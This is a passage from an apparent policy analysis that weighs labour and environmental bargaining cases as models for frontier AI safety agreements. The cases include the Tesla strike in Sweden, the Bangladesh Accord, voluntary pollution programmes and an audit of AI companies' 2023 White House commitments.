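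Companies have reasons to sign, including the peace obligation and the freedom to replace some statutory rules. In *The EU Minimum Wage Directive*, Selberg (2026) counts these incentives as part of the legal model. If a company refuses, the union can strike, and workers at its suppliers can stop serving it even while their own agreements are in force.

The small number of strikes could mean that employers fear them, or that most employers don't mind an agreement. Cases where an employer held out are more informative. When the American chain Toys R Us opened in Sweden in 1995, it hired only non-union workers and refused to sign an agreement. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla strike*, the shop workers' union struck for three months, other unions joined in, and the company eventually gave way.

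### Three years of conflict at Tesla

Tesla arrived in Sweden in 2013. It has no factory there, but it sells cars and services them in its own workshops. IF Metall, the metalworkers' union, started organising the workshops only in 2019, according to Social Europe's *The Tesla dispute*. Slørdal (2026) reports in *Tesla-streiken er over. Forbundsleder tar selvkritikk* that the union's leader, Marie Nilsson, later admitted the union had waited too long.

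Tesla refused to sign the collective agreement. According to WageIndicator's *Sweden* (2026), the company argued that its pay, which includes stock, already matched or exceeded the agreement's standard. That may be true, but Tesla could change those terms whenever it liked. An agreement would have given the union a right to enforce them.

The strike began on 27 October 2023. An analysis in Social Europe, by a supporter of the strikers who has written a book on the dispute, puts the number who walked out at about 40 mechanics in ten workshops. The Next Web's *Tesla ended Sweden’s longest strike by buying out every last striker* puts it at about 120 in seven. At the strike's height, around 80 of Tesla's roughly 400 Swedish employees were out. About 40 percent of the union's members at the company never joined the strike.

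Fourteen unions from four countries took sympathy action. Cleaners and waste collectors stopped serving Tesla's premises, and other workers cut off supplies and services that were harder to replace.

| Pressure on Tesla | Tesla's response |
|---|---|
| Mechanics stopped servicing cars | Brought in staff from its workshops in at least 14 European countries |
| Dockers in Nordic ports refused to unload its cars | Used lorries and passenger ferries |
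| A blockade at a Swedish factory stopped supplies of a safety component | Moved production to a plant abroad |
| Postal workers refused to deliver number plates | Sued the postal company and the Swedish Transport Agency |
| Network operators did not connect new charging stations | Sued the operators |

By August 2026 Tesla had lost all of these lawsuits except one, which was still before the Supreme Court. In June an appeal court held that the Transport Agency met its duty to supply number plates by handing them to the postal company, even though they never reached Tesla. One judge dissented (Engstrand, 2026, *Oenig kammarrätt ger myndighet rätt mot Tesla*). The courts had upheld the unions' right to put pressure on the company, but Tesla sold and repaired cars throughout.

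State mediators gave up in the autumn of 2025. IF Metall's chief negotiator, Simon Petersson, said in Dagens Arbete's *Simon Petersson om den kritiserade jojo-strejken* (2026) that none of the union's measures had directly threatened Tesla's business. The union therefore changed tactics. In June 2026 it sent 40 mechanics back to work, apparently planning to call them out again later and cause chaos, according to Krokene's *Ny strategi fra IF Metall* (2026).

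Some of the strikers strongly opposed the plan. They were also unhappy with how the union had handled the tax on their strike pay and with its demand that everyone do 40 hours of picket duty. Tesla had already paid a few strikers to resign, and it now made offers on a much larger scale, beginning in Malmö. Petersson told strikers elsewhere what had happened in Malmö, and he suspects the news led more of them to leave.

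By August, Tesla had still not signed anything, and IF Metall had no members left at the company. B.T.'s *En knap tre år lang strejke mod Tesla i Sverige slutter* (2026) reports that about 80 people had taken money to leave. Evertiq's *Efter tre år* (2026) reports that IF Metall called off the strike from 19 August, after 1,027 days, and that the electricians' union withdrew its sympathy action on the same date.

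### Why Tesla could hold out

The buyouts are confidential, so outsiders don't know what they cost. But even at 2 million kronor each, 80 buyouts would total about 17 million dollars, and the company's annual revenue is nearly 100 billion dollars.

Tesla also had more at stake than the wages of a few hundred Swedes. It had almost 128,000 employees worldwide in 2023, and none of its workplaces had a collective agreement. Unions also saw the dispute as larger than Sweden. Early in the strike, Bender quoted the head of IndustriALL, a global union federation, as saying that unions had to defeat Tesla's business model and that Sweden was "the best place to start". The strikers could threaten only Tesla's Swedish business, while Tesla was trying to stay free of unions everywhere. A small country bargaining with a global AI developer would face the same mismatch.

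Tesla was also unusually hard to blockade. According to the analysis in Social Europe, a company of the same size with its production and suppliers in Sweden would have been negotiating within weeks. That is a judgement, but it is consistent with the fact that agreements cover 98 percent of blue-collar workers in Swedish companies of that size. Local workers would have even less to block at an AI developer that sells access to its models over the internet, unless it had data centres in the country.

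The way the strike ended shows another weakness. Under Swedish law, a union has the right to negotiate with an employer only if it has members who work there or used to. IF Metall's power to strike depended on current members, so Tesla could remove its opponent by paying about 80 people to leave. If AI developers have to negotiate with a body that represents the public, its powers shouldn't depend on particular people a developer could pay to drop out. For example, a developer sued by a group of authors might settle with each of them privately, leaving nobody to demand general terms.

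IF Metall called the outcome a failure but said Tesla had improved conditions during the strike (Alvarez 2026, *IF Metall's Tesla Sweden strike ends after nearly three years*). If so, the threat of an agreement helped workers somewhat, even though no agreement followed. But Tesla can withdraw those improvements now that nobody is left to strike over them.

One defeat does not show that the Swedish system has stopped working, and Tesla is an extreme case. In *Tesla versus national models*, Bender, Greer and colleagues (2026) document that the company has also resisted unions in Germany and the United States, and they worry that it will make such methods normal for other employers. Swedish unions can tolerate one employer with 400 employees outside the system, but they would have much more trouble with fifty such employers.

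### Laval and the limits on industrial action

European law has restricted what unions can do to foreign employers outside their agreements since a dispute over a school in Vaxholm, near Stockholm. In 2004 the Latvian company Laval sent builders to work there. The Swedish building workers' union demanded that Laval sign a Swedish agreement and pay 145 kronor an hour. Laval refused and signed an agreement in Latvia instead. The union blockaded the site, electricians joined in sympathy, and Laval's Swedish subsidiary went bankrupt.

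In December 2007 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the unions. It accepted that taking collective action is a fundamental right but held that this blockade unjustifiably restricted Laval's freedom to provide services in another member state. EU law let a host country require foreign companies to pay their posted workers a minimum wage set by statute or by a generally applicable agreement, but Sweden had no minimum wage of either kind. The unions wanted Laval to negotiate over pay without knowing in advance what it would have to pay, and their demands went beyond the minimum protection that EU law allowed.

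The Swedish Labour Court ordered the unions to pay 550,000 kronor in damages in 2009. Parliament limited industrial action against companies that post workers to Sweden in 2010, then relaxed the limits in 2017.

The judgment did not protect Tesla, because the strikers worked for its Swedish subsidiary. But Tesla used the EU's rules on posted workers to bring in replacements. Those rules explicitly preserve the right to take collective action, so IF Metall could still strike, though the posted workers made the strike less effective.

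A foreign developer could cite Laval to argue that a boycott to enforce an AI safety agreement restricts its access to the market, especially if it can't find out beforehand what it has to do to satisfy the organisers. A published statutory standard that applied equally to domestic and foreign companies would be easier to defend.

### The Minimum Wage Directive

Sweden and Denmark had Laval in mind when the EU proposed a directive on adequate minimum wages. Selberg writes that Swedish politicians, unions and employers all opposed it, partly on political grounds and partly because they believed the EU had no power to adopt it. The EU adopted it anyway in October 2022.

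The directive does not oblige any country to introduce a statutory minimum wage or to extend its collective agreements. The two governments were mainly concerned that, if the EU could legislate on pay at all, later legislation or a court judgment might give individual workers a right to an adequate wage. Judges would then have to decide what unions and employers now settle between themselves. Sweden implemented the directive on the premise that it created no new individual rights.

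Denmark asked the Court of Justice to annul the directive in January 2023, and Sweden supported it. Their case, C-19/23, relied on a treaty article that excludes pay, the right of association and the right to strike from the EU's powers over social policy. In November 2025 the court annulled only parts of the directive that interfered directly with pay. According to the Swedish National Mediation Office's *How Europe Is Putting the Minimum Wage Directive into Practice*, these were essentially four criteria that countries had to use when setting a statutory minimum wage:

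- its purchasing power, given the cost of living
- the general level and distribution of wages
- the growth of wages
- long-term productivity

The court also struck out a rule that stopped countries with automatic indexation from using it to lower their minimum wage. It upheld the rest, including the duty to promote collective bargaining. Countries where agreements cover less than 80 percent of workers must also draw up an action plan to raise coverage.

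Denmark therefore won only on rules about statutory minimum wages, which it does not have, and lost on the rules that apply to it. Neither country has had to change much. Sweden told the European Commission that its existing model already met the requirements, and the Mediation Office expects the directive to have little practical effect there. Danish coverage is 81 percent, just above the threshold of 80. If it fell below that, Denmark would have to write a plan, but it could still leave wages to unions and employers.

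An AI law could use a similar threshold, leaving the details of testing to negotiated agreements as long as these covered enough of the industry, and applying a statutory standard if coverage fell. The threshold would have to count dangerous models rather than employees, and 80 percent would probably be too low.

### Extension in Finland, Norway and Iceland

Most European countries deal with outsiders by extending agreements to them. The Mediation Office counts 22 of the 27 EU members as having some system for this, although many rarely use it. Sweden and Denmark are the only members with neither extension nor a statutory minimum wage. The other Nordic countries all make at least some agreed terms binding on outsiders, in different ways.

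| Country | How an outsider becomes bound | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | A state commission confirms that an industry's agreement is representative, and it then applies to every employer in the industry | Labour inspectors |
| Norway | A public board extends minimum terms, mainly where foreign workers risk worse conditions | Labour inspectors |
| Iceland | A statute makes agreed pay and terms the minimum for everyone in the same occupation and area | Mainly unions |
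| Sweden and Denmark | The employer signs or joins an association, sometimes under threat of industrial action | Unions |

Norway passed its law in 1993, when it was about to join the European single market and expected more competition from low-paid foreign labour. The board first used its power in 2004, the year the EU expanded eastwards. Finnish employers must follow much more of an extended agreement than Norwegian employers do.

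Extension would have solved only part of the problem at Tesla. The company would have had to pay at least the industry's minimum wages, which it said it already did. It would not have had to recognise IF Metall or negotiate with it about anything else.

The wage gap that extension could close in Sweden also seems modest. In 2023, according to official figures that Selberg cites, blue-collar employees with a collective agreement earned a median of 30,900 kronor a month and those without one earned 29,100, a difference of about 6 percent. These figures don't adjust for occupation or company size, and a median can hide serious underpayment at the bottom.

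Evidence from other countries suggests that extension raises wages but reduces employment. In *30,000 Minimum Wages* (2021), the economist Pedro Martins used monthly data on Portuguese workers and companies to compare industries before and after an extension. Workers who kept their jobs earned more, but employment and total wages in the affected industries fell by about 2 percent on average, mostly because companies hired fewer people. The effects were stronger in small companies. In *High Unemployment Yet Few Small Firms* (2012), Jeremy Magruder estimated that extended agreements in South Africa reduced employment in an industry by 8 to 13 percent, mainly in small companies. Neither country is much like Norway or Finland, so the size of these effects may not carry over.

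Large companies may therefore support extension because it lets them agree to terms they can easily afford and have the state impose those terms on smaller competitors. Leading AI developers could do the same by negotiating an expensive audit procedure and then asking the government to require it of every developer. To prevent this, a government could limit extension to models above a certain capability level, or let smaller companies use a cheaper method to show that they are safe.

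Extension's effect on compliance is less clear. An extended agreement gives labour inspectors a rule to enforce at workplaces where the union has no members, but it also binds many employers who never wanted it and may try to evade it. The comparison of 17 European countries described earlier found fewer workers below the minimum where coverage was higher. That does not show whether extension itself improves compliance, because countries can reach high coverage without it.

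In Nordic Labour Journal's *Collective agreement extensions*, Jelle Visser, a Dutch expert on bargaining, says extension undoubtedly stabilises collective bargaining. If competitors can't undercut the agreement by staying outside it, companies have less reason to leave their association. But companies that must follow an agreement anyway may see less reason to join.

Swedish and Danish unions resist extension partly for this second reason. Extension would also take some control from them, because public authorities would decide which agreements count, and inspectors or ordinary courts might interpret them. And workers who get the agreed wage by law may feel less need to pay union fees. These objections matter most where unions are strong. In Visser's comparison of 21 countries, only Sweden and Denmark had both high coverage and more than 60 percent of both employers and employees in organisations.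 Unions in a country without such strong organisations have much less to lose by asking for the state's help.

### Hilfr and the Danish platforms

Danish unions have also had to deal with companies that say they employ nobody. In April 2018, Hilfr, an online platform where households book cleaners, and the large union 3F signed one of the world's first collective agreements for platform workers. Cleaners became employees after 100 hours of work on the platform unless they opted out, and employees received a minimum wage, sick pay, holiday pay and pension contributions. Others remained freelancers, for whom the platform set a minimum hourly fee.

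The Danish competition authority objected to the minimum fee. Competition law treats freelancers as businesses, so a common minimum price can count as price-fixing between competitors. In August 2020 Hilfr promised to drop the minimum fee for freelancers and to make sure that the workers it called employees really were employees, for example by bearing the financial risk of their work. The authority obtained a similar promise on minimum fees from Happy Helper, a rival platform with no collective agreement.

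Hilfr signed willingly, but few of its competitors did. In 2021, 3F and the Danish Chamber of Commerce reached an agreement for food delivery couriers. Just Eat applied it, while its competitor Wolt continued to use couriers it classed as self-employed. Just Eat therefore had to pay the agreed wages and benefits while competing with a company that did not. When a platform relies on freelancers, the union also has few employees to call out on strike.

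The European Commission removed part of the legal obstacle in 2022 by issuing guidelines under which it will not use EU competition law against collective agreements on the working conditions of self-employed people who work alone through digital platforms. Without that kind of assurance, companies that sign an agreement can face legal risks that outsiders avoid. AI developers that agreed to slow down would run a similar antitrust risk.

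### Which remedies need the state

Unions can bring in most employers outside an agreement with very little help from the state, because those employers gain enough from signing. Sympathy action depends on laws that permit it, though it seems equally private, and the United States and Britain ban it. If American chip makers and cloud companies jointly refused to serve an AI developer until it signed a safety agreement, they could face antitrust claims, so they would probably need legislation or a clear exemption first.

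Governments can also reward companies that sign. The analysis in Social Europe proposes making collective agreements a condition of public support for green industry. A government could buy AI services from, or offer cheap land and power to, only those developers that have a safety agreement. This would give the government influence over developers who want its support, but a company as determined as Tesla might do without it.

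Extension binds employers who would never sign, but it always requires a public decision and an agreement worth extending. Finland's commission can extend an agreement because enough of the industry already follows it, so the companies outside it are usually a minority of smaller ones. In frontier AI, one of the largest developers might be outside the agreement. If two or three of the leaders refused to negotiate, a government that extended the others' agreement would be imposing terms that much of the industry had never accepted. It would then need as much political support as a statute requires, and it might do better to write the safety standard itself.

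## Evaluations of negotiated safety and environmental agreements

Nordic wage agreements are limited evidence that bargaining can control hazards, because hazards are much harder to check than wages. Agreements on factory safety and pollution are closer to the AI case, and researchers have compared some of them with weaker schemes and with companies that never joined.

### The contract after Rana Plaza

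Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, with garment factories above a bank and shops. Large cracks appeared on 23 April 2013. The bank and shops closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in after hearing that the building was safe. It collapsed and killed 1,134 people. According to *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017), auditors had recently checked two of the factories against a voluntary code, and the foreign brands that bought the clothes had no legal duty of care to the workers.

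In 2012 labour groups tried to get brands to sign an agreement on building safety, but could not find the four companies needed to bring it into force. In May 2013, within weeks of the Rana Plaza factory collapse, 43 brands signed its successor, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, and more than 200 eventually joined. Eight Bangladeshi unions and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, were the other parties. The brands apparently bargained only because of a disaster, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI developers will bargain before one happens.

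The brands accepted several duties:

- to help fund the programme, on a sliding scale up to $500,000
- to keep up their purchases from Bangladesh for two years
- to make their suppliers repair hazards by fixed deadlines, on commercial terms that let the suppliers afford it
- to stop buying from factories that failed to comply

If a brand broke the agreement, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and enforce the result in the courts of the brand's home country. Factory owners were not parties to the agreement, so the unions put pressure on them through the brands, whose orders the factories needed. A union or government could try to put pressure on an AI developer through its large customers in the same way.

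### Inspections, repairs and arbitration

Regular inspections under the Accord began in February 2014. Brown (2014), in *Bangladesh blowback*, called them the first genuinely independent inspections in any global supply chain. The inspectors published photographs of the hazards, along with deadlines for fixing them, and about a dozen factories had to evacuate temporarily. By the Accord's second anniversary, engineers had inspected 1,500 factories and found 54,432 problems, according to the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance that includes many of the brands.

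By April 2019 the total had passed 100,000 hazards, and factories had fixed 89 percent of them. But Clean Clothes Campaign's *Bangladesh Government's Safety Inspection Agencies Not Ready to Take Over Accord's Work* (2019) also reports that more than half of the 1,688 factories still lacked adequate fire detection and alarms, and that 40 percent had not finished their structural repairs, six years after a structural failure prompted the programme. A simple count gives a missing exit sign the same weight as an overloaded column. An AI developer could likewise fix most of the defects an auditor found and leave the most dangerous ones until last.

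The unions used the arbitration clause against two brands in 2016. The dispute was over whether the brands had made suppliers meet the repair deadlines and had negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. One brand settled in December 2017. The other settled a month later, and IndustriALL announced that it would pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or at most about $13,000 per factory. It would also pay $300,000 into a fund to support supply-chain workers. The tribunal ended both cases in July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that the brands had met all the settlement terms by then.

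The sanction worked in the sense that two reluctant brands paid. But the tribunal never decided whether they had broken the agreement, so other brands learned little about what would count as a breach. Because the two brands' names remain confidential, shoppers could not respond to one either.

Factories faced the harsher penalty of losing every Accord customer at once. Donaghey and Reinecke describe two cases. At one Dhaka factory, union members reported that the building was overloaded, and managers forced nine workers to resign. After a six-month investigation, the Accord ordered their reinstatement with back pay, and the managers complied. At BEO Apparel, which supplied the discounter Lidl, managers sacked 48 workers who had attended a meeting called by the Accord. The owner refused to take them back and eventually closed that factory and another. The workers received severance pay.

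### The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety

Some American brands, led by Gap and Walmart, would not sign a legally binding agreement with unions. In July 2013 they set up their own scheme, the Alliance, which grew to 29 companies. It had a similar inspection programme but placed much weaker obligations on its members. The 2018 figures in the table come from the news site Devex.

| | Accord | Alliance |
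|---|---|---|
| Role of unions | Signed the agreement and sat on its steering committee | Advised through a committee |
| What brands legally owed | Fees, continued purchases and supplier repairs, subject to arbitration | Fees |
| Factory that punishes a worker for reporting danger | Loses all member brands | Each brand decides |
| Hazards fixed by 2018 | 84% | 90% |
| Factories cut off by 2018 | 96 | 168 |

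The weaker scheme did at least as well on repairs. It also cut off more factories, although it had carried out fewer than half as many initial inspections (662 against 1,454). Large buyers can evidently discipline their suppliers without a contract with a union.

Donaghey and Reinecke's account suggests that the Alliance did well partly because the Accord existed, so the Alliance's results don't show that the contract was unnecessary. Many factories supplied brands in both schemes, so the two agreed on common inspection standards, and critics constantly compared them. The Alliance adopted protection against reprisals only after its labour committee asked for it, and it had created that committee under pressure to match the Accord. This account is based on 69 interviews and on documents, and there is no way to test how the Alliance would have done without the Accord. But the earlier audits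 that failed to examine Rana Plaza's structure give some indication of what brands' voluntary efforts achieved before the Accord.

The Alliance was clearly better at one thing, getting money to workers when an unsafe factory closed. It paid them up to two months' wages from a central fund, often within days. The Accord entitled workers to more but left unions to negotiate payment with the factory owner. Workers had received everything they were due at only one of eight factories that had shut. Some trade unionists who had signed the Accord told the researchers they preferred the Alliance's faster payments.

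### Factories under neither scheme

The Bangladeshi government took charge of exporting factories that belonged to neither scheme, and in early 2019 it listed 745 of them. The factories reported fixing 36 percent of structural hazards, 37 percent of electrical hazards and 31 percent of fire hazards, compared with 89 percent overall under the Accord. In another government database, 346 of 400 factories had fixed 20 percent or less. Clean Clothes Campaign and its co-authors had helped create the Accord and wanted to stop the government from closing it, but they took these numbers from official records. *The Political Economy of Private and Public Regulation in Post-Rana Plaza Bangladesh* (Bair, Anner and Blasi, 2020) also found that the Accord had improved safety much more than the Sustainability Compact, the main public reform programme.

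Some factories entered the government programme because the private schemes had expelled them. Of 114 that the Accord had dropped as critically unsafe, half were still open in 2019. The Alliance dropped another factory, Anzir Apparels, which had no adequate fire alarm or safe emergency exits, but only the government could have closed it permanently. The factory closed in 2016, reopened to make clothes for other buyers, and caught fire in March 2019.

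The gap between 89 and about 35 percent probably exaggerates what the Accord achieved, because of selection bias. Factories that supplied well-known brands tended to be larger, and may have had more money and better managers before 2013, so they might have made more repairs even without the Accord.

*Paradigm Shift or Business as Usual?* (Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman, 2020) reports a 2017 survey of 1,500 workers from 240 factories, who were interviewed at home so that managers could not influence their answers. In factories that belonged to one of the two safety schemes, 91.5 percent of workers said that building safety had improved since Rana Plaza, compared with 53.2 percent elsewhere. After adjustment for factory size, the quality of the workers' committee and a few other factors, this 38-point gap shrank to about 22 points among the larger factories. Unmeasured differences could explain some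 of the remaining gap. The survey also could not distinguish between the two schemes, because only 1.5 percent of the workers were in factories that belonged to the Alliance alone.

Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* avoids the problem with a randomised experiment. Boudreau worked with the Alliance's brands at 84 factories and chose half at random for early enforcement of a law that requires joint safety committees of workers and managers. Enforcement meant a little training and six months of close monitoring. Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations and scores on a safety index by 0.16, both small effects. Visits to factory clinics fell by about 15 percent. Enforcement did not significantly harm wages, employment or productivity. Four or five months later the gain in compliance remained, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.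 Badly managed factories did not improve.

This experiment is the strongest evidence from Bangladesh that private enforcement can change what factories do, but it tested only one part of the weaker scheme. No similar experiment has tested the Accord's arbitration clause or the duty to stop buying.

The improvement also left workers worse off in some ways. Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020), in *The Effect of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, used labour surveys from 2003 to 2016 to compare garment workers with other workers. After Rana Plaza, working conditions in the industry improved, but women's wages rose at first and later fell. These results reflect all the reforms together, including a higher minimum wage. In Kabeer and colleagues' group discussions, workers complained that managers had cut overtime but expected 10 to 12 hours' worth of work in eight. A company can still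 recover the cost of an agreement by changing terms that the agreement doesn't cover.

Deaths are a poor measure of success here. In 2018 a campaigner told Devex that safety problems in garment factories had killed only about 40 workers since Rana Plaza. But a collapse on that scale is so rare that five years without another would have been likely even without any repairs. Anyone evaluating an AI safety agreement will have the same difficulty.

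### What happened after the handover

Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government wanted foreigners to stop running the inspections, and the government went to the country's Supreme Court to end the Accord's work there. This led to a new Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, which has handled complaints since June 2020. Brands, unions and manufacturers' associations each hold six of its 18 board seats. The brands' obligations continued under a new contract that took effect in September 2021, according to IndustriALL's *International Safety Accord begins with 91 garment brands and retailers* (2021). So the factory owners gained a share of control over inspections, and unions could still enforce the brands' promises.

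Progress after that was slow. The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reported that more than 70 factories had made less than half of the required repairs, and that 373 had not completed structural work. Unions complained that the council could not legally compel factory owners to complete the repairs. In April 2026 IndustriALL's *Thirteen years on* put the repair rate at 81 percent, lower than in 2019. The decline may not mean that safety got worse, because the programme has since taken in new factories and started to inspect boilers, which would add hazards there has not yet been time to fix.

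Serious accidents still happen. At least nine people died in a gas explosion and fire at a textile company in September 2026, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire*. An earlier fire in the Mirpur area of Dhaka killed at least 16 people at a garment factory and chemical warehouse with locked exits. No signatory brand bought from that factory, as far as the Accord knew, so the Accord's inspectors had never covered it.

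The agreement has nevertheless lasted and spread. The International Accord reported that by September 2026, 300 brands had signed and were buying from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan. But unlike most statutes, the agreement needs regular renewal. In April the parties were preparing to renegotiate the Bangladesh programme, which was due to expire at the end of the year. IndustriALL's general secretary worried that brands might try to weaken it.

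### Voluntary environmental programmes

Governments have made hundreds of deals with companies over pollution. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed the evidence in *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003). Companies had met most of the targets, but the OECD found only a few cases where the environment had improved significantly more than it would have anyway. It thought many schemes would work better if companies faced a real threat of other measures, as Segerson and Miceli's model predicts.

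A target can be easy to meet if companies are already heading towards it. Suppose companies in a programme cut their pollution by 40 percent while others cut theirs by 20 percent. If the members were already on course for a 35 percent cut before they joined, the programme added only five percentage points, not the 20-point difference between the two groups.

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. No counterparty could enforce their pledges, though anyone could look up each plant's releases in a public register. Releases had fallen by 50 percent by 1994, a year ahead of schedule. But the EPA measured from 1988, three years before the programme began, and other rules already required companies to phase out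 two of the chemicals because they damage the ozone layer.

Later studies tried to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined. They typically estimated how likely each company was to join, based on characteristics such as its size and past pollution, and used that estimate to correct the comparison. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that the programme had reduced releases in the chemical industry, but Gamper-Rabindran (2006) found no reduction in that industry after excluding the two ozone-depleting chemicals. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) attributed the decline to a trend that had started earlier, while Innes and Sam (2008) found an effect, along with evidence that members were rewarded with fewer inspections. The simple before-and-after figure therefore greatly overstated the programme's effect, which may have been zero.

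Under Climate Challenge, which began in the mid-1990s, American electricity companies made voluntary pledges to the Department of Energy to limit greenhouse gases. Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider (2000) found that joining had no effect on emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) also found no difference on average between members and non-members, but early joiners reduced their emissions more than late joiners. They concluded that many latecomers had joined for appearances. An AI pledge that starts with a few committed developers could likewise lose much of its meaning if others later join for appearances.

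The Dutch agreements on industrial energy use had stronger government backing. In the 1990s the government and industry associations typically agreed to improve energy efficiency by 20 percent between 1989 and 2000. Companies wrote plans and reported every year to a government agency, and those that refused to join could face stricter conditions in their environmental permits. Efficiency improved by about 22 percent. Rietbergen, Farla and Blok (2002) estimated what companies would have saved without the agreements and attributed only a quarter to a half of the savings to the agreements and the accompanying subsidies and advice.

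A British study comes closest to comparing an agreement with a statute. From 2001 the government taxed businesses' energy use but gave an 80 percent discount to plants that accepted negotiated efficiency targets. Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014) addressed selection bias by using the eligibility rules for the discount, which had little to do with plants' plans to save energy. Plants that paid the full tax reduced their energy intensity and electricity use substantially more than those with agreements, with no significant loss of jobs. The negotiated targets were a poor substitute for the tax, perhaps because companies knew better than officials what they could easily achieve.

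### Negotiating the text of a regulation

Parties can also bargain over what a binding rule will contain. An American agency normally drafts a regulation itself and then invites comments. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first brings together companies, campaign groups and other interested parties to try to agree on a draft. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits.

Cary Coglianese tested whether negotiating rules saves time and reduces litigation in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). The EPA's negotiated rules took about three years on average, roughly as long as its ordinary ones. Opponents challenged six of the twelve negotiated rules in court, compared with about a quarter of the agency's rules overall and about a third of its major ones. Negotiation also created new disputes, such as over who should take part and whether the final rule matched the agreement.

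Philip Harter, who had helped to develop the method, replied that Coglianese had counted minor lawsuits and included delays unrelated to the negotiations. The study covered only twelve rules, so a few cases either way would change the result. The agency also chose which rules to negotiate, which could have skewed the results in either direction. Still, the study gives no reason to expect that AI companies and their critics would write a regulation faster than officials could, or that those who lost out would accept it.

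### Which features went with success

The two schemes in Bangladesh and the Dutch energy agreements probably led to the most change. In each, someone outside the company checked its work, and companies that did nothing faced a penalty. The two American programmes had no penalty.

| Scheme | Could a counterparty enforce it? | Who checked | Cost of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | Yes, unions | Independent engineers | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories |
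| Alliance | No, apart from fees | Specialist auditors | Lost orders for factories |
| Dutch energy agreements | Partly, through permits | Government agency | Stricter permit conditions |
| 33/50 | No | Companies reported their own releases | Bad publicity |
| Climate Challenge | No | Companies reported their own results | Little |

The evidence is strongest for the sanction. Boudreau cites Amengual and Distelhorst (2019), who compared Gap supplier factories that narrowly failed an audit with those that narrowly passed. The two groups should have been almost identical otherwise. Failing led factories to improve only when it carried a threat of fewer orders. Boudreau's own experiment supports close monitoring, at least where managers are competent.

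The inference is weaker for the other features because they tend to occur together. The Accord had a named counterparty, independent engineers, public reports and two kinds of sanction, so we can't tell from its results which of them mattered. Publication did not make 33/50 a clear success, and the Alliance achieved a high repair rate without giving unions any power over its members. A counterparty with enforceable rights may matter most when companies lose interest, as the two brands in the arbitration apparently had. The threat of law was present in the Dutch case, but the brands in Bangladesh were responding mainly to public outrage.

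The Accord could also draw on existing public standards, which no AI agreement can yet do. Its engineers inspected factories against standards based on Bangladesh's national building code, which the state had written but failed to enforce. The brands and unions negotiated over who would inspect, who would pay and what would happen to a factory that refused, but they did not have to develop structural standards from scratch. Parties to a frontier AI agreement would have to write many of the standards as well as enforce them.

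## Audits of the safety promises AI companies have made

Researchers who wanted to know whether AI companies had kept their 2023 promises to the White House first had to decide what the promises meant, whereas the engineers who inspected Bangladeshi factories could measure a building against a code. The companies' promises included "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children", but the text did not define what would count as doing either.

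### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that follow their wording. One of them is external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. Two researchers separately scored 16 companies, the original 15 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met the indicator, so press reports and leaks did not count.

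The companies earned about 53 percent of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged about 41.

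Every company described what its models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested for every kind of risk listed in the commitments. OpenAI had a high total score but got no point for empowering its trust and safety teams.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The study's abstract gives the average as 17 percent, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. The lower figure must be closer, because the other five companies scored at most two points out of three, so the average for all sixteen cannot exceed 21 percent. The next lowest average, 34 percent, was for the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws.

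The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent, but half of them made no models that produce either and mostly got their points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent.

### What a score based on public documents can miss

A company may keep a promise without publishing any evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a zero on any of the others may mean only that the company published nothing. This matters most for model weights, because a company that described its defences in detail would be helping thieves. The researchers accept this but reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose something too. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it does not show that the companies that published nothing had poor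 security.

In 2024, the MIT Technology Review journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories directly what they had done, and six replied. According to the later study, their answers showed more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information and public reporting. Companies could have told her about promises they had kept privately, but the overall picture was still similar. However, the answers were brief and came from the companies themselves.

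The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company also undermined it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

Even a perfect score would not show that the promise had changed a company's behaviour. As with the American 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals, some companies may have promised things they were already doing. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

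They recommended that future commitments be more precise, fit each company's role in the industry, and let the public verify what companies have done, for example through a report after six months.

### Twenty promises to write a framework

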